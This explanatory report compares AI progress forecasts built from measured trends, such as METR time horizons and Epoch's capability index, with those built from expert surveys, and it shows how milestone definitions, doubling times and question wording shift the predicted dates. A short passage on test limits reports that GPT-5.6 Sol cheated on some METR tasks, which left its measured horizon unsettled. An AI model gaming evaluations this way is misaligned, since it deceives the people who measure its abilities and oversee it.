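# Forecasting AI progress from measured trends or from expert estimates, and what the choice does to predicted dates and takeoff

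## Two starting points for dating advanced AI

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI will reach a stated level of ability and how fast it will improve after that. A forecaster can extend a measured trend into the future, such as the growing length of the tasks AI completes, or ask people what they expect, usually AI researchers or experienced forecasters of world events. This starting point is the forecast's basis, and forecasts with different bases can differ by decades on when advanced AI will arrive.

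The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that closed in May, in which the median expert on a standing panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development. Their largest single piece of evidence was an outside estimate of how fast one company's AI research is moving.

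Part of the 23-year gap exists because the two dates are for different milestones. An AI that can replace the researchers at an AI company may not be able to replace accountants or lawyers. But the different milestones don't explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is roughly as demanding as the panel's AGI, yet the median panelist gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it comes this century. The forecasts were also made six months apart, which matters because as late as August, the most bullish AI Futures author gave the Superhuman AI Researcher no better than even odds of arriving before 2029.

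### The milestones

Three of the milestones below come from the AI Futures Project, which defines them in full in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Two come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest published survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023 with 2,778 participants. The milestones are in rough order from easiest to hardest.

| Milestone | Used by | What AI must be able to do |
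|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | Code so well that a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than its AI coding tools |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project | Do AI research so well that a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI |
| AGI, as the panel defines it | Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, in a commercial product |
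| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Grace and colleagues | Accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Grace and colleagues | Carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, with machines that people could build |

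An AC and a SAR differ in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AC lets a company run its experiments sooner, but people still have to decide which ones are worth running. The requirements for TED-AI extend beyond AI research to nearly everything a person can do at a computer. As a test, the AI Futures Project asks whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

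The panel's AGI is hard to rank by difficulty against the other definitions. It requires a lower level of human performance than TED-AI, but it adds a price cap and a commercial release, and a company could have such a system in-house for some time before selling it. A footnote in the institute's post gives yet another standard, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. HLMI and FAOL are harder than the rest because they include physical work, which requires capable and cheap robots.

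HLMI and FAOL should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Respondents put them 69 years apart, with median dates of 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest, among other explanations, that some people read the occupations question as asking when employers will adopt the machines, although it told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) show the same misreading in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, where they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The distinction between the two is still useful because, as they point out, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect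 on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Forecasters also use the same name for different systems. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* (April 2025), a SAR had to do the best researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The later definition requires only the productivity of the best researchers, without the old one's thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold numbers. A SAR date from early 2025 and one from late 2026 are therefore dates for different systems. HLMI also has an older, looser meaning from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only that machines match an ordinary person in most professions.

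### Timelines, medians and takeoff

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, with some probability on each year and often some on never. People usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance, which doesn't show how the probability is spread across other years or how much is on never.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, shows how much a single date can leave out of a forecast. All three forecasters gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by some point in the first half of 2027. Their medians were November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Their 90% dates were, in the same order, April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. So three people who share a model and talk to each other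 constantly differed by about five months in their 10% dates and by forty years in their 90% dates. The survey of researchers has a similarly wide spread, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Both sets of forecasts are also conditional. The panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If one person held both views, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their unconditional median would then be later, between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the conditional forecast reaches 75%. The AI Futures forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so anyone who expects regulation, a pause or a war over chip supplies would need to add time to them.

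Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding humans, and forecasters try to predict whether it will take months, years or decades. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, defines the timeline as the time until an automated coder (AC) or a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and takeoff as the time from there to superintelligence and beyond. The AI Futures Project also measures takeoff from the AC. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from AC to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance that it would do so in under three years.

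A forecaster can expect a late first milestone and a fast takeoff, or an early milestone and a slow takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, early dates tend to come with fast takeoffs because some of the same assumptions lead to both. Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, was unsure that was right. He suggested that if the milestone comes late, companies will have accumulated so much computing power that the takeoff could be extremely fast.

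### Four ways to reach a date

In practice, forecasters use four methods. They extend a measured trend, ask people for a date, ask people about past progress and extrapolate from their answers, or build a model whose inputs come from data, judgement or both.

Extending a trend to predict a date requires a present value, a growth rate and a threshold at which the milestone counts as reached. The August update includes a simple version based on labour uplift in coding, which is how many times more productive AI makes software engineers. It assumes that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an AC threshold of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

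All three numbers are partly guesses. For the present uplift, Kokotajlo had a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. He also had a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic, with an average of 4, and a colleague's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. The same calculation gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2, and September 2027 with an uplift of 4. The Anthropic surveys implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, but Kokotajlo chose five, partly in deference to researchers who felt that growth was slower. The threshold is even less certain, since nobody has seen an Automated Coder.

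Forecasters more commonly extend the trend in time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The threshold they set on this trend can change because of an impression. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder (AC) would need from three years to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. METR, which measures time horizons, has published its suspicion that the concept is too poorly defined to settle a key parameter in a forecast of this kind.

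When people are asked for a date, their answer rests on their own judgement, which may draw on a trend or a hunch about what current methods lack, but the survey records only the year. The answer also depends on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked in how many years high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance, the answers came to 17 years. When they asked for the probability of HLMI by certain fixed years, the answers implied 34 years. Estimates also differ between groups. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review from March 2025, put the date for a 25% chance of AGI at 2026 for the heads of AI companies, about 2032 for published AI researchers, and 2047 for a group of superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-term questions) who had answered in 2022, though the groups did not all use the same definition.

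The third arrangement asks experts about past progress. Each expert estimates what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their field has covered since they joined it, and the analyst extends that pace. If a field covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the remaining three quarters would take another fifteen. Grace and colleagues did this within the same survey, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. The direct question about HLMI gave 24 years, and the one about FAOL gave 93. The comparison is loose because the 19 years refer to each respondent's own area of AI, while the other figures cover all tasks or all occupations. Even so, switching from the direct HLMI question to past progress changed the answer by five years, far less than the nearly seventy-year change from switching tasks to occupations.

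This projection relies on judgement for both the fraction, since nobody has measured "a quarter of the way to human level", and the assumption of a constant pace. Most respondents doubted that the pace had been constant, with 60% saying that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and 17% saying it had been faster in the first. If progress keeps accelerating, a projection that ignores the acceleration will tend to give dates that are too late.

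Models combine several inputs and compute how they interact. The AI Futures Model starts from the time-horizon trend, adjusts for growth in computing power and for the help AI gives to AI research, and runs many simulations with different settings to produce a distribution. The AI Futures Model states that data support only some of the settings and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". One of these guesses is the shape of the time-horizon trend. Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025 gave an AC around 2029 if doublings got quicker over time and 2034 if they stayed the same length. Lifland moved his own version's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which it leaves out. There is less to measure for takeoff, and AI 2027 called intuitive judgement necessary because the evidence was too thin to extrapolate conclusively.

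Combining forecasts adds another layer of opinion. When the research group Epoch AI reviewed published timelines, it separated models from judgement-based forecasts. It then weighted both by its staff's subjective probabilities that a model's assumptions were sound or that a forecaster was well calibrated.

All four arrangements rely on judgement, and they differ mainly in where it enters and whose it is. In a trend or a model, it enters through a few named numbers, so a critic who thinks the threshold should be 32 rather than 20 can change it and see the date move by about three months. A critic can't adjust a survey this way, because the respondents' reasoning isn't recorded. But a survey averages over hundreds or thousands of people, while a model's settings may be the work of three. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and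 look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

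## Extending a measured trend to a threshold

To predict a date from a present value, a growth rate and a threshold, a forecaster must first choose which quantity to extend and which years of past data to fit. Two careful forecasters can make these choices differently enough that their predicted dates are several years apart.

Forecasters prefer to extend trends in quantities that have no ceiling, because a plain test score stops at 100% and progress seems to slow as models near the top. Some extend the trend in the computing power that companies use for training. Those who want to measure ability itself mostly use METR's time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale.

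### How METR measures time horizons

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them as quickly as they can, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it lacks reliable human times, it uses estimates. METR then gives AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps, six attempts at each task, and its staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

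Models fail more often as tasks get longer. In the method that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, a logistic curve captures this pattern for each model. The chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls off with length. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%, and it can be a good deal shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

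The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

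Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The best models then had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's newest measurements, from November 20, use a new set of much longer tasks and appear in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

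### How Epoch AI builds its index

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over many years. Once the best models score close to 100%, the test can't tell them apart and developers move on to a harder one. Epoch AI gets round this with item response theory, a technique that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is

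score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from results on 41 benchmarks. The method can place two models on the same scale even if they took none of the same tests, as long as other models link them, such as a third model that shares one test with each. Good scores on hard benchmarks raise a model's estimated capability more than good scores on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, explains the statistics. It also uses the results to make simple forecasts and to look for sudden accelerations, which might appear if AI began to automate AI research.

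The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that record a week later. An Epoch AI data insight from September 2026 estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

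The ECI has grown roughly linearly, so a forecaster can estimate the time left to a threshold by dividing the remaining points by the points gained per year. Setting the threshold is harder, because nobody knows what score an Automated Coder (AC) would get. Epoch AI can convert an ECI value into expected scores on individual benchmarks, but that helps only if an existing benchmark captures the milestone. Another option is to translate the index into time horizons. At 14 ECI points a year and one horizon doubling every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to a little over four points.

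### From the trend to a date

For a quantity that doubles at a steady pace, the formula is

time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. This example starts from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, which is consistent with Todd (2026). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* puts the crossing of three hours in April. If an AC needs an 80% horizon of one work-year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. That is 37 months at four months per doubling, which gives June 2029, or 65 months at seven months per doubling, which gives October 2031.

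Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. If every doubling lasts a fraction *r* of the previous one, and *n* doublings remain, the formula becomes

time left = first doubling time × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling is 10% shorter than the last (*r* = 0.9), the trend reaches one work-year in 25 months instead of 37. The table also includes a stricter threshold of three work-years, or 6,000 hours.

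| Doubling time | One work-year | Three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months throughout | 37 months (June 2029) | 44 months (January 2030) |
| 7 months throughout | 65 months (October 2031) | 76 months (September 2032) |
| 4 months at first, each 10% shorter | 25 months (June 2028) | 27 months (August 2028) |
| 7 months at first, each 10% shorter | 44 months (January 2030) | 48 months (May 2030) |

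The doubling time matters most because it multiplies everything else. The threshold and the present value enter only through a logarithm, so tripling the threshold adds about 1.6 doublings, and halving the starting horizon adds one. But forecasters can disagree about the threshold by far more than a factor of three. In the original timelines model for AI 2027, Eli Lifland set it at ten years of work and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. That 80-fold difference moves the predicted date by 25 months at the faster pace and 44 at the slower one.

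The same calculation can start from METR's November results. Faisal's account doesn't give the success rate for the working-week horizon, but METR's headline figure is normally the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, as it was for GPT-5, it is now about eight hours. The work-year is then eight doublings away, which takes 29 months at the new pace of 3.6 months per doubling. That gives a date of April 2029, two months earlier than the calculation from May. With a doubling time of seven months, the date would be July 2031.

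### The April 2026 update

The AI Futures Project changed several of these inputs at once in its first quarterly update of 2026. Its forecasters had assumed that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, because METR's revised task suite gave a faster trend, the newest models stayed on that trend, and a closer look at the older data also suggested faster doubling. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from three years of work to one. His median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

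The simple formula gives an idea of how much each change mattered to Kokotajlo's forecast. Starting from 3.1 hours, a three-year threshold and a 5.5-month doubling time give 60 months. Changing only the doubling time reduces this to 44 months, and also lowering the threshold reduces it to 37. The measured doubling time therefore accounts for about 16 of the 23 months, and the lower threshold, which reflects Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6, accounts for the other six or seven. Lifland's forecast supports this reading, since his median moved by a similar amount although only Kokotajlo reported changing the threshold. The project's actual model gives earlier dates than the formula because it lets doubling times shorten and allows for AI's help with the research.

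The forecasters also had evidence that doesn't fit into a formula. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Researchers the forecasters respected at AI companies were still predicting automated AI research sooner than the AI Futures Project did. The project gave their views some weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one would arrive by then.

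### Whether the faster trend will last

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the revision that the forecasters adopted, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A time horizon of 3.1 hours would reach the one-year threshold in 60 months at the rate since 2019, but in 27 months at the rate since 2024. The two calculations differ only in the start date of the fitted trend.

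The case for the longer window is that short windows contain few models and the recent growth may have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the revised figures, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Spending on one kind of training can grow much faster than total spending only while it is a small part of the total. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was also cautious. The doubling time had been about 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt interpreted this as somewhat faster progress without any very large jumps.

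The faster trend has held so far. Todd recalls often forecasting halfway between the two trends in early 2025, which proved too slow. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar compromise. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised that to 24 hours in case the recent pace continued. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. The 3.6-month doubling time in November is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not shown up. It could still come in 2027. But the fast period now covers most of the growth from minutes to a working week, and a forecaster who still uses a seven-month doubling time needs a specific reason to expect a slowdown.

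Some of the apparent speed of progress depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Some estimates for older models went down and some for newer ones went up, and METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through that easy range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes,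 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour. Some of the growth in horizons in 2023 and 2024 therefore took relatively little improvement. The continued fast pace since then is more impressive because the later growth took more.

The human times are uncertain too, but this affects the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through METR's whole calculation, and the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the formula, a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks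 to stronger people, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for.

### Faster-than-exponential curves

The shrinking doubling times in the table have drawn heavier criticism. The original AI 2027 timelines model gave roughly 40% probability to an exponential curve and about as much to one on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A computational physicist who went through the model's code in 2025 objected that "superexponential" covers infinitely many curves and that the data are not enough to choose among them. Two such curves, each with three adjustable parameters, can both fit METR's measurements closely, although by 2030 one reaches an infinite time horizon and the other reaches only a few months of work.

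The 10% rule produces this infinity because the total time for successive doublings approaches a limit of ten times the length of the first. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at three hours or three seconds. Choosing such a curve therefore largely settles the date before current models' capabilities are considered. The limit is also why tripling the threshold adds only two months in that row of the table, compared with more than six at a steady pace.

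Past data give little support to a superexponential trend. Kwa and colleagues compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted models up to March 2025 much better. In tdo's thread, one reader pointed out that AI 2027's superexponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. Models passed three hours the following April, so the line was early by around half a year. The 50% horizon went from 50 minutes in early 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, or 5.6 doublings averaging a little under four months each. A steady exponential at the post-2024 rate would account for that growth.

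The argument for the upward bend is mainly that long tasks are made of shorter ones. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a team can divide a month-long project, and projects lasting years nearly always consist of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, some could manage a project while others did the parts, and together they might make steady progress on work of any size. Beyond some point, further doublings would then require almost no further improvement in the agents. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because breaking up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months, but she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software.

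That is a reasonable argument for expecting doublings to get shorter eventually, but it doesn't establish when they will start to shorten or by how much, and 10% is a guess. The physicist's criticism still applies to the precise dates such a curve produces, even if doublings do get shorter. Lifland accepted some of the objections and revised the model, but still disagreed about the method.

### When the tests run out of hard tasks

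Horizons have also become harder to measure. METR estimated that 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

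Because there are few tasks near the top of the difficulty range, a few results can change the estimate substantially. The 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, the two ends of that interval give forecast dates about 15 months apart. In a March 2026 post, METR warned that results were also becoming more sensitive to the analysis, after it corrected a modelling mistake and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A 20% reduction delays the forecast date by only five or six weeks.

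Cheating creates a larger problem. In June, METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports the estimate as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

The longer tasks in the November suite answer part of this objection, since METR can again measure the best models. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because timing a person on weeks of work is slow and expensive. The ECI is easier to extend to stronger models, because Epoch AI can link a harder benchmark to the existing ones through models that have taken both. Its growth of 14 points a year is based on many tests rather than five long tasks. But translating the index into working time requires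 METR's horizons, which brings back their uncertainty.

### Whether the trend tracks real work

METR cautions against using its time horizons to measure AI's ability to do jobs. Its tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically, while most work involves other people and results that no program can score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

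Scores on one test of real work have risen about as fast as benchmark scores. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Such growth would be hard to explain if models were only getting better at passing tests.

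Models have done less well on work inside organisations. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two are practically level on the ECI. A single index can miss a difference of that size, and a forecast that extends the index will miss it too.

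The new METR suite includes a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR's staff could use in their research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal writes, though, that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few of these tasks to fit a trend to them yet. The skill they test is close to the research taste that separates a Superhuman AI Researcher from an AC.

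OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on its own researchers' use of agents. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real research work, compared with a working week on METR's suite. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

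*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend are badly misleading. At 80% success, the time horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The same models' ECI scores, converted to METR time horizons, implied horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

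These two findings affect a predicted date differently. If real work is always 33 times harder than the benchmark, a forecaster only needs to add log₂(33), or about five doublings, which take 20 months at the faster pace. A high threshold can already include this allowance, as Lifland's ten years deliberately did. But if the gap keeps growing, horizons on real work double more slowly than METR's, which multiplies the whole wait. This part of Naam's argument would change forecasts most, but it rests on only a few months of data from one company.

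Critics told Naam that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert from, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the data, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks can shorten an 80% horizon considerably. If 15% of the tasks researchers hand over can't be done as asked, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That would help explain why the internal horizons are so short, but not why they grew slowly, unless the share of impossible tasks went up. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

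## Asking researchers for a date

Researchers who are asked for a date can allow for the messy work that benchmarks don't measure, and nobody has to choose a threshold on a chart. But their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked, and an analyst still has to combine thousands of conflicting estimates into one year.

The best-known dates of this kind come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey produced the widely quoted estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047.

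### From questionnaire to headline

In 2023 AI Impacts looked for everyone who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found contact details for around 20,000 people and invited them all to take a survey. To encourage replies from people with no special interest in the subject, it offered them about $50 each, sent many reminders and kept the invitation vague, giving the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. 2,778 people took part.

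Most respondents saw only some of the questions. AI Impacts asked 1,714 people about tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and a separate group of 774 about occupations (full automation of labour, or FAOL). It told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats. Half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, estimated the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half received three periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within each. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, and each person kept the same one throughout.

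Three points don't make a full timeline, so the analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. They used the gamma distribution, for which the chance that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

F(t) = (1 ÷ Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, integrated from 0 to t ÷ θ

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The median answers in the first format were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years fits these answers well, giving probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at 5, 20 and 50 years.

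The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't generally pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some of the fits were very poor. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This was partly because the fitting method treated an error of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same error near 50%. Adamczewski tried a better error measure, and then more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined result much, so the choice of curve matters less than the problems discussed next.

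In the last step, the analysts averaged the respondents' curves by taking the mean probability for each future year. The "median" dates that Grace and colleagues published, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, are the years in which these average curves reach 50%. The average curve for FAOL reaches 10% in 2037. The published medians are not the dates given by the median respondent, though the two can be close.

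### Asking for a year or for a probability

Adamczewski published the raw answers, which show how much the format matters. The table gives the answers for HLMI, with the range that contains the middle 70% of respondents.

| What the respondent had to supply | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
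| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

The survey randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the question. One group was asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and the median respondent said in 20 years, or 2043. The other group was asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years. Its median respondent gave only a 30% chance within 20 years, and 50% only at 40 years, or 2063. Because assignment was random, the two groups should hold the same views on average, so the 20-year difference comes from how the question was asked.

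The second group's answers look much like the first group's with every waiting time doubled. Doubling *θ* in the gamma curve above from 17 years to 34 gives 10% at 10 years, 24% at 20 and 50% at 40. The averaged curves have the same ratio, 17 years against 34. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The headline date would have been 2040 with only the first format and 2057 with only the second.

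The effect appears in questions about automating shop sales work as well as in questions about machines that can do everything. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. That year was later than about 85% of the answers from people who gave years. Questions that name distant years may prompt people to spread their probability out, or questions that name a 90% chance may prompt them to think of a year by which the matter will surely be settled. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

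### Asking about tasks or occupations

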